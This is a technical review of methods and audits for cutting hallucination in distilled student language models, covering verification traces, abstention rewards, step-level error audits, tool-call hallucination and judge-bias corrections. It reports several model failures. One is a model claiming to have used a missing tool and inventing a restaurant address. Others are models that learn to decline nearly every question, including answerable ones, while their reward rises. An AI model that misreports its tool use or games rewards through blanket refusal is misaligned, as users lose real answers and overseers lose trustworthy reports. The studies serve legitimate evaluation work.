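The teacher's text is a poor guide to when the student should abstain because of the knowledge mismatch between the two models. If the teacher can answer 70 of 100 questions and the student can answer only 40 of those 70, text that marks the teacher's limits perfectly still gives confident answers to 30 questions on which the student would have to guess. A developer has to find the student's limits by testing the student itself.

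### VeriFY

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, describe VeriFY, which trains a model to check its own answer before giving it. They built a trace for each training question in five stages:

1. **First answer.** The student answers the question.
2. **Checking question.** A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, asks about the same fact in another way.
3. **Second answer.** The student answers the checking question without seeing its first answer, then uses that reply to answer the original question again.
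4. **Judgement.** The larger model decides whether the first and second answers agree.
5. **Reply.** The trace ends with the answer if they agree and with an abstention if they don't.

After training, the student writes every stage itself.

In one trace, the question is who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. The student first answers Eisenhower. The checking question is which leader held office in that year, and the student answers Truman both times. Because these answers conflict with the first, the trace ends in an abstention, although Truman is correct.

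Ordinary training on this trace would make "Eisenhower" more probable. VeriFY therefore masks false answers, which means that the training loss skips them:

loss = −Σ log p(token), summed only over stages without a false answer

The masked text stays in the trace, so the student still learns what to write after a false answer. A stricter version, span masking, masks everything up to and including the last false stage. If the second answer is also false, the student trains only on the judgement and the abstention.

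The training loss still includes some false statements. The judgement in the Peanuts trace repeats that the first response named Eisenhower. One type of checking question assumes the error, for example by asking when and why Toronto became Canada's capital.

The researchers trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion weights on TriviaQA. They compared VeriFY with refusal training, which replaces a model's wrong answers with refusals, as Wee and Baghdadi did. Each cell gives the percentages of all questions that the model answered correctly and wrongly.

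| Model | Before training | Refusal training | VeriFY, no masking | VeriFY, false stages masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 46.6 / 13.2 | 49.3 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1 / 42.8 | 41.1 / 8.1 | 44.1 / 6.7 | 52.5 / 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 59.3 / 8.9 | 60.9 / 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 73.8 / 10.4 | 75.0 / 10.1 |

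The paper's abstract reports that hallucination fell by between 9.7% and 53.3%, and recall by between 0.4% and 5.7%. The paper never defines what these are percentages of, and they match none of its tables. The TriviaQA results are safer to cite. Across the eight models and both kinds of masking, wrong answers fell by between 4.7 and 32.4 percentage points, which is 32% to 76% of the wrong answers the models gave before. Correct answers fell by between 1.1 and 6.2 points.

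The paper uses its own definition of recall, which is correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers and questions that the model used to get right but now declines. The masked versions had recall between 85.0% and 94.3%, so they declined at least 5.7% of the questions in that sum.

Nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. Gemma-3-4B declined 0.1% of the questions before training and 33% afterwards.

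Masking raised the number of correct answers in all eight models, but in five of them the unmasked version gave fewer wrong answers than either masked version. Masking seems mainly to have made the models more willing to answer. These results don't show that masking stops a model from learning falsehoods. Showing that would require testing whether the trained model repeats the false answers in the traces it was trained on.

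The most useful experiment for distillation is by Altinisik and colleagues, who trained models on traces written by other models. The table shows how many questions each student then declined. The first column of figures gives the results for span masking, the version that led to the fewest abstentions in these four models.

| Student | Its own traces | Another model in its family | Another family |
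|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.9% | 4.3% (from 9B) | 4.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.3% | 16.8% (from 2B) | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.7% | 15.4% (from 7B) | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3% | 24.7% (from 3B) | 0.3% |

Traces from another model family barely taught the student to abstain. The researchers suggest this is because each family represents uncertainty differently internally. That doesn't explain why, within a family, a larger model's traces also worked poorly while a smaller model's worked well. The knowledge mismatch is a simpler explanation for that result.

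### Why agreement is weaker than an outside check

Two matching answers show that an answer is stable, but it may still be false. A student that has stored Toronto as Canada's capital will probably give Toronto however the question is worded. A consistency check works better when the student is guessing, for example at a birthday it never learned, because guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next.

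During training, VeriFY's student never sees a false answer that passes the check, because the researchers used the answer key to keep only two kinds of trace: those in which the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, and those in which it was wrong and they disagreed. In use, there is no answer key to remove false answers that pass. On HotpotQA, a question set that VeriFY did not train on, 44% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were still wrong after training, down from 56% before.

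When a model repeatedly gives the same false answer, checking it against an outside source can reveal the error. If a developer has sources for the training questions, consistency is therefore better as a first filter than as the final check.

### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

VeriFY lengthens the trace to help the student decide whether to answer. Longer reasoning without such a structure has less predictable effects. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models from 2025 on three sets of factual questions without search. They instructed most of the models to answer only when sure. They varied how long each model reasoned and counted wrong answers as a share of all questions.

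Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy much. On SimpleQA, it raised the share of wrong answers by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The share fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a 14-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question at two lengths of reasoning. When Grok-3 mini reasoned longer, 93.1% of the replies that stopped being hallucinations became abstentions and 6.9% became correct answers. For the distilled student, 88.8% became abstentions. The opposite happened in gpt-oss-20b, where 95.0% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Longer reasoning mostly changed whether these models answered rather than what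 they could recall.

The traces suggest how an abstention turns into a false answer. In one, gpt-oss-20b first writes that a researcher received an award "maybe in 2005", mentions a CV and a list of winners that it cannot consult, and ends up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appear 17.2% of the way through long SimpleQA traces, compared with 45.7% in short ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the long traces had more than eight times as much text, so a wrong answer could still appear after more text in a long trace than in a short one.

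No published study seems to repeat this comparison on the leading models of 2026, and the nearest results are mixed:

- *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without thinking. On questions about what would happen next in a described world, thinking raised the hallucination rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. It slightly reduced errors about what the description contained and barely changed the results on uncertainty. These questions don't test factual recall.
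- *PhantomBench* found that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less about things that don't exist at medium effort than at low effort. However, at medium and high effort the model often ran out of space before it finished.
- *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3 models change some TriviaQA answers from right to wrong.

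### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can also make a student less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The prompt allowed the models to reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

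The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by removing a condition or making it vague. In one problem, the model must find which number someone erased from a list of consecutive numbers, without being told that the list starts at 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with the unanswerable problems, it replied "I don't know", the only reply that earned a reward on such problems.

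| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary rewards | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable general questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (contest problems) correct | 57% | 50% |

The right proportion of unanswerable problems in the training data depends on the student. With 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still declined only 4% of the word problems, and it needed 30% to learn to abstain reliably. With 50%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%. About 13% of the o3-mini training problems that the researchers checked by hand were not valid unanswerable problems.

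Shi and colleagues conclude from the 99% score that the model learned the limits of its own knowledge, but no one knows the answers to the questions it was scored on, such as where all aliens are located. The study did not test factual recall with answerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored even higher.

### Rewards with three values

A developer can instead score an abstention above a wrong answer on ordinary questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The usual reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

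The difference matters because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose two of four attempts abstain and two are wrong. Under the usual reward, all four earn −1, and the student learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, they average −0.5, so the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers get −1.

If some attempts are right, an abstention still earns 0, so its advantage is positive only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The reward therefore sets a confidence threshold of 50%. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes a reward for abstaining that ranges from +1 when every attempted answer is wrong to −1 when every one is right.

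Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four, with and without retrieved documents. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again as correct / wrong. R-Tuning is a form of refusal training that uses "I don't know" as the answer to any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
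| None | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 / 75.2 | 41.1 / 58.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Without documents, the three-way reward removed more than 60% of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. This is better evidence than the results on unanswerable questions, because the same test also measures how many correct answers the model kept. With documents, the right-or-wrong reward still produced the most correct answers.

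Such a reward can also teach the student to decline every question, because a student that is wrong more often than right scores below zero on average and can raise its score to zero by declining. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, observed this in a model with 1.5 billion weights, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

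Increasing the penalty for wrong answers doesn't reliably raise the confidence threshold for answering. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 3. Che and colleagues show that the threshold then returns to 50%.

One proposal is to have the student answer every question and report its confidence, with rewards for both correctness and accurate confidence. A program then withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The reward for correctness seems essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics with two common confidence rewards, went from abstaining on 3% of problems to about 99%. This is probably because a model can always predict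 its score perfectly by declining to answer and reporting zero confidence.

If the student never abstains during reinforcement learning, the reward has no abstentions to reinforce. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes a related point about its inconclusive reinforcement-learning results. If every attempt in a group is an answer, changing the penalty for answering shifts all the rewards equally and has no effect. Some fine-tuning on abstentions should therefore come before reinforcement learning. In the same study, a separate program that learned which answers to release worked better on TriviaQA but did poorly on another set of questions.

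### When an abstention is worth having

Abstaining helps when it replaces a wrong answer and hurts when it replaces a right one. A student that declined half of all questions at random would halve both its right and wrong answers, so its error rate on the questions it attempted would not change.

Methods differ widely in how many right answers they lose for each wrong answer they remove. In Gemma-3-4B, masked VeriFY removed 28.7 points of wrong answers and lost 4.6 points of right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.16 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Refusal training removed another 6.0 points of wrong answers and lost another 11.4 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good.

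Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and found that the best setting depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The scores below count a right answer as 1 and an abstention as 0.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

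They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure subtracts 1 for an error. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, a positive reward for abstaining does better.

Sometimes a model abstains mostly on questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. Wei and colleagues gave the models school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% and answered 16.3% wrongly, while the R-Tuning model solved 2.4%, answered 6.4% wrongly and declined 91.3%. The drop in wrong answers would look like a success if only hallucination were reported.

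The value of abstaining also depends on what happens to the question afterwards. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining equal to the usefulness of the fallback. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Abstaining is better if the question then goes to a person or a larger model whose response is worth 0.5, and worse if the user is left with nothing.

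## Testing whether errors fell or moved

A student model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may still write just as many false statements. Some errors may have become abstentions, and others may have moved into the traces, the tool calls or subjects that the developer did not test, so an audit has to measure all of these. The most detailed published audit examines the traces of a medical model.

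### More right answers and more false steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (May 2026), Jiang, Peng and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's reasoning traces for questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of US medical licensing exams. They tested the student before and after training on 1,273 other MedQA questions. Each version answered every question 64 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its vote.

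To audit the reasoning, the researchers split one trace per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, mark each step as correct, false or uncertain. The model saw only the question, the correct answer and the step it was judging, and was told to ignore tone and confidence. The step error rate leaves out the uncertain steps, about 9% of the total.

| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
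|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, one attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Right answer, vote of 64 | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Expected calibration error | 9.6 points | 3.4 points | – |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

A developer who measured only answers and calibration would have called this a success. The traces also shortened, from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0. The published counts imply that false steps per trace rose from 2.4 to 3.2 on average, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

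Even traces that reached the right answer contained more false steps after training. On the 784 questions where both versions reached the right answer in the audited trace, the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If a developer kept only the student's right-answer traces to train another model, more than a third of the judged steps would be false. Cautious words such as "may" and "probably" were about as common after training as before, so the tone gave readers no sign of the extra errors.

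### Checking the judge, the style and the splitting

The judge might have rated the distilled student worse because of something in its writing other than errors, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit in several ways, mostly on the first 500 questions.

| Version of the audit | Step error rate before | Step error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
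| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Traces split into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| Traces split every fixed number of words | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinical expert, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% |

For the style test, Kimi rewrote the original student's steps as prose and the distilled student's steps as a numbered outline, and the gap remained. The rates were higher with the new splitting rules because one piece of text could contain several claims.

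The ratings from GLM and Hunyuan are weaker support than they appear in the table. The two models left between 52% and 76% of the steps unrated, and counting all of those steps as correct would shrink the rise to 1.6 points with GLM and 0.25 points with Hunyuan.

The clinical expert did not know which model had written each step. The expert estimated 2.4% for the teacher, compared with Kimi's 17.3%. A sample of 150 steps is too small to establish a 13-point rise on its own, but the result is consistent with the much larger automatic audit.

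The traces' error rate rose in all seven versions, which is good evidence that they became less accurate. The size of the problem is much less certain, since the original student's error rate ranges from 9.7% to 60.1% depending on the judge and how the text is split.

### Which students got worse

The researchers repeated the experiment with other students on 500 questions, using one attempt per question and Kimi as the judge.

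| Student | Right answers | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

Mistral-7B was the exception. It started with the fewest right answers and the most false steps, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's traces gave it abilities that the stronger students already had. That may be right, but the judge labelled 14.9% of Mistral's steps uncertain after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were false, its step error rate would be about 57% both before and after training.

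When the weaker Qwen3-14B taught the 8-billion-weight student, both accuracy and step errors rose less. Voted accuracy rose to 78.8%, compared with 84.4% under the stronger teacher, and the step error rate rose to 41.1%, compared with 50.3%. On MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, the accuracy of the student distilled from DeepSeek barely changed (59.6% before, 59.4% after), while its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

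Outside medicine the results were milder. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, a separately trained student's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, and its step error rate barely changed (9.2% to 8.6%). On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, accuracy stayed at about 92.5%, but the step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The researchers don't count GSM8K as a repeat of the medical result, because the teacher's own step error rate there, 8.8%, was higher than the untrained student's. However, the rise would still be 3.1 points if every uncertain step were correct.

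Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of the explanation unverified. For example, checking the option letter can confirm a model's diagnosis, but not the claims in its reasoning trace about symptoms, mechanisms and the diseases it rules out.

### Where the extra right answers came from

Voted accuracy rose by 9.7 points, but single-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.4. A small shift in the attempts can change which answer wins the vote. Suppose 28 of 64 attempts give the right option and 30 give the same wrong option. If training moves two attempts from that wrong option to the right one, the right option wins by 30 to 28.

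Distillation corrected the student's vote on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the student's second most frequent answer. On 48 questions, the student had never chosen the right option in 64 attempts, and distillation corrected only 7 of those.

Training therefore mainly helped the student choose between answers it could already reach, which requires little new medical knowledge compared with writing a physician's explanation. On the questions where the right option had ranked second, the step error rate rose by 10.9 points even though the votes improved.

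To test whether the distilled student picks an option first and then invents reasons for it, the researchers measured the probability of its eventual answer before it wrote any reasoning. That probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation, so the student was less committed to an answer at the start.

### The only filter checked answers

The student in this study imitated the teacher's traces, and the only filter kept traces whose final answer was right. Nobody removed the false steps, so the study does not test training on verified steps. The audit shows that answer scores can miss a large rise in false statements and that filtering for right answers does not prevent one. It does not show how much filtering out false steps would help.

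Removing false steps may not be enough. The teacher's steps were false 17.3% of the time and the distilled student's 50.3%, so copying the teacher's mistakes is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The knowledge mismatch could explain more of it. If it does, the developer would also have to remove true claims that the student doesn't know.

### Invented tool calls

A model that uses tools can hallucinate tool calls as well as facts. A tool call is a structured request that a program carries out, such as the name of a weather service and the city to look up. A hallucinated call names a tool that does not exist or supplies inputs that the tool does not accept.

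For *The Reasoning Trap* (October 2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues built a test from 296 tools. In one half, they asked the model to use a tool when none was available. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the task was impossible. In one case, they asked Qwen2.5-7B to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have. The model wrote that it had used the tool, and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

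| Comparison | No tool available | Irrelevant tool only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary → distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary → distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

The distilled models did much worse, but distillation was not the only difference. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists base models as the starting points of the R1-distilled students, while the ordinary models in this comparison had been trained to follow instructions. The hallucination rates also include direct answers as well as invented tool calls, because the judge, DeepSeek-R1, counted any direct answer as a hallucination on the grounds that nobody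 could answer without the missing tool.

An experiment on a single model is more convincing. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that require tools. When the model had to think before each call, its hallucination rate with no tool available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. When it made calls without thinking, the rate rose only to 41.4%. They attribute the difference to the reasoning itself. But the version that thought first also learned the task much better, so training may have changed it more overall. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version's rose only to 0.28.

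A standard test of tool use would not have revealed the problem, because the score on one such test rose from 13.6% to 23.5% during the same training. Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given hardly helped, and the rate was still 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on the original tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

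The interface a model uses to call tools also affects how often it names tools that don't exist. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, prompts designed to provoke bad calls. The models named nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote calls as free text, but only 3 times when the interface enforced a fixed format. All 3 of those errors came from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. A developer should therefore test the student in the interface it will use.

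Iyer also describes a simple safeguard, a program that checks each call against the list of real tools and their permitted inputs and rejects any that don't match. It can't catch a valid call to the wrong tool.

### Six scores

A developer who wants to know whether errors fell or moved needs a separate score for each place they can go.

| Where errors can appear | What to count |
|---|---|
| Answers | Correct, wrong and declined answers on new questions from the trained subject |
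| Steps | False and true steps per trace, and the step error rate |
| Factual recall | Wrong answers to factual questions without search |
| Tool calls | Invented tools and inputs, including on requests that no available tool can fulfil |
| Abstention | Unanswerable questions declined, and answerable questions attempted |
| Untrained subjects | Answers that changed from right to wrong, by subject |

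Factual recall should be scored separately from reasoning because a method can improve reasoning while slowing the learning of facts, as soft labels did in mid-training. Released distilled models also often scored lower on SimpleQA than the models they started from.

Tests of abstention need to measure both how often a model declines unanswerable questions and how often it correctly answers answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-weight model before and after training to abstain. The share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined rose from 35.7% to 89.3%. But after training it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the share of all answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Training on reasoning can make models abstain too little. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that it made models worse at declining questions they should not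 answer, even as their accuracy rose. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models compared with their instruction-tuned versions.

For untrained subjects, Harmon and colleagues compare the two versions question by question, so that gains don't hide losses. On multiple-choice tests they also subtract the losses that guessing would produce:

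lucky losses = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (options − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of the questions changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 2 of those 15 percentage points (0.20 ÷ 3 × 0.30), which leaves a loss of 13% of the questions. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random.

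They applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved a lot in mathematics and logic and lost little in most subjects, but lost a moderate amount of general knowledge and a large amount of cultural knowledge. Some apparent losses in other models were only formatting errors. For example, one code model answered with a number when the test required a letter. The developer should therefore read a sample of the lost answers before concluding that the student forgot anything.

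### The comparison students

A before-and-after comparison can't show that checking the steps caused an improvement, because many other things change during training. The developer needs at least four versions of the same student:

- the student before training;
- a copy trained on step-checked traces from the teacher;
- a copy trained on unchecked traces from the same teacher, matched in questions, number and length;
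- a copy trained on the student's own traces.

The difference between the checked and unchecked copies is the effect of the check. If the check also selects for right answers, the unchecked traces should be limited to ones with right answers too.

The copy trained on its own traces shows how much of the change comes from further training rather than from the teacher. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its score on the kind of reasoning being trained from 46.8% to 41.0%. Fine-tuning it on its own selected answers barely improved that score, and the model still lost some of its general abilities. Without this comparison, a developer might have blamed the teacher for all of the loss.

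As with the baseline, the developer should test all four versions on the same questions with the same settings, and split their traces by the same rule. Training each copy several times with different random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance. Before training, the developer should also decide which score has to improve and how much the other five can worsen.

### One judge, separate error rates

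The same judge should rate all four versions, and it should not be the teacher or a closely related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judging models favour students trained on text from the judge itself or a related model.

Using one judge is still not enough, because it may make different mistakes on different students. When the judge's error rates are known from a sample that people have labelled, a standard formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, corrects the reported rate. In terms of false steps it is

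true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The judge in the earlier example caught 90% of false claims and wrongly flagged 15% of true ones, so the measured error rate was 45% when the actual rate was 40%. If training made the student write more like an expert but left its actual error rate at 40%, the judge might catch only 60% of the false steps and wrongly flag 5% of the true ones. The measured rate would then fall by 18 points, to 27%.

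If the developer corrects the second figure with the judge's old error rates, the false improvement looks even larger, because (27 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15) gives 16%. With the new error rates, (27 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5) gives the true figure of 40%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind.

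Fiedler got better results from a method that needs a labelled sample from each model. It takes the model's accuracy in that sample and adjusts it by the difference between the share of answers the judge marked correct in the full test and in the sample. In the biology comparison, this method put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When the catch rate is barely above the false alarm rate, no correction is reliable, and the developer needs a better judge or more human labels.

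### A 40% reduction that fails the test

Suppose a company announces that training on verified steps "cut hallucinations by 40%" in its medical student model, meaning that wrong answers to 1,000 medical questions fell from 300 to 180. A full audit of the four versions gives these hypothetical results.

| | Before | Own traces | Unchecked traces | Checked traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers: correct / wrong / declined | 600 / 300 / 100 | 615 / 285 / 100 | 700 / 190 / 110 | 705 / 180 / 115 |
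| Step error rate | 20% | 21% | 34% | 27% |
| Wrong answers, 1,000 recall questions | 400 | 410 | 480 | 475 |
| Invented tool calls, 300 impossible requests | 30 | 32 | 80 | 78 |
| Declined, 200 unanswerable questions | 120 | 118 | 85 | 90 |
| Wrong answers, 1,000 questions on untrained subjects | 350 | 355 | 390 | 385 |

The 40% figure is accurate, but nearly all the improvement came from training on the teacher's traces, since the student trained on unchecked traces improved almost as much. Checking the steps accounts for at most 10 of the 120 wrong answers that disappeared, and a difference of 10 in 1,000 could easily be chance.

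The other rows show that the student now gives 75 more wrong answers to recall questions and 35 more on untrained subjects, so the total number of wrong answers across the three sets of 1,000 questions fell only from 1,050 to 1,040. The student also invents more than twice as many tool calls as before and declines fewer unanswerable questions.

The step error rate rose by 14 points without the check and by 7 with it. The company could therefore claim that distillation reduced wrong answers to medical questions and that checking the steps prevented about half of the rise in false steps, but not that verified steps made the student hallucinate less.
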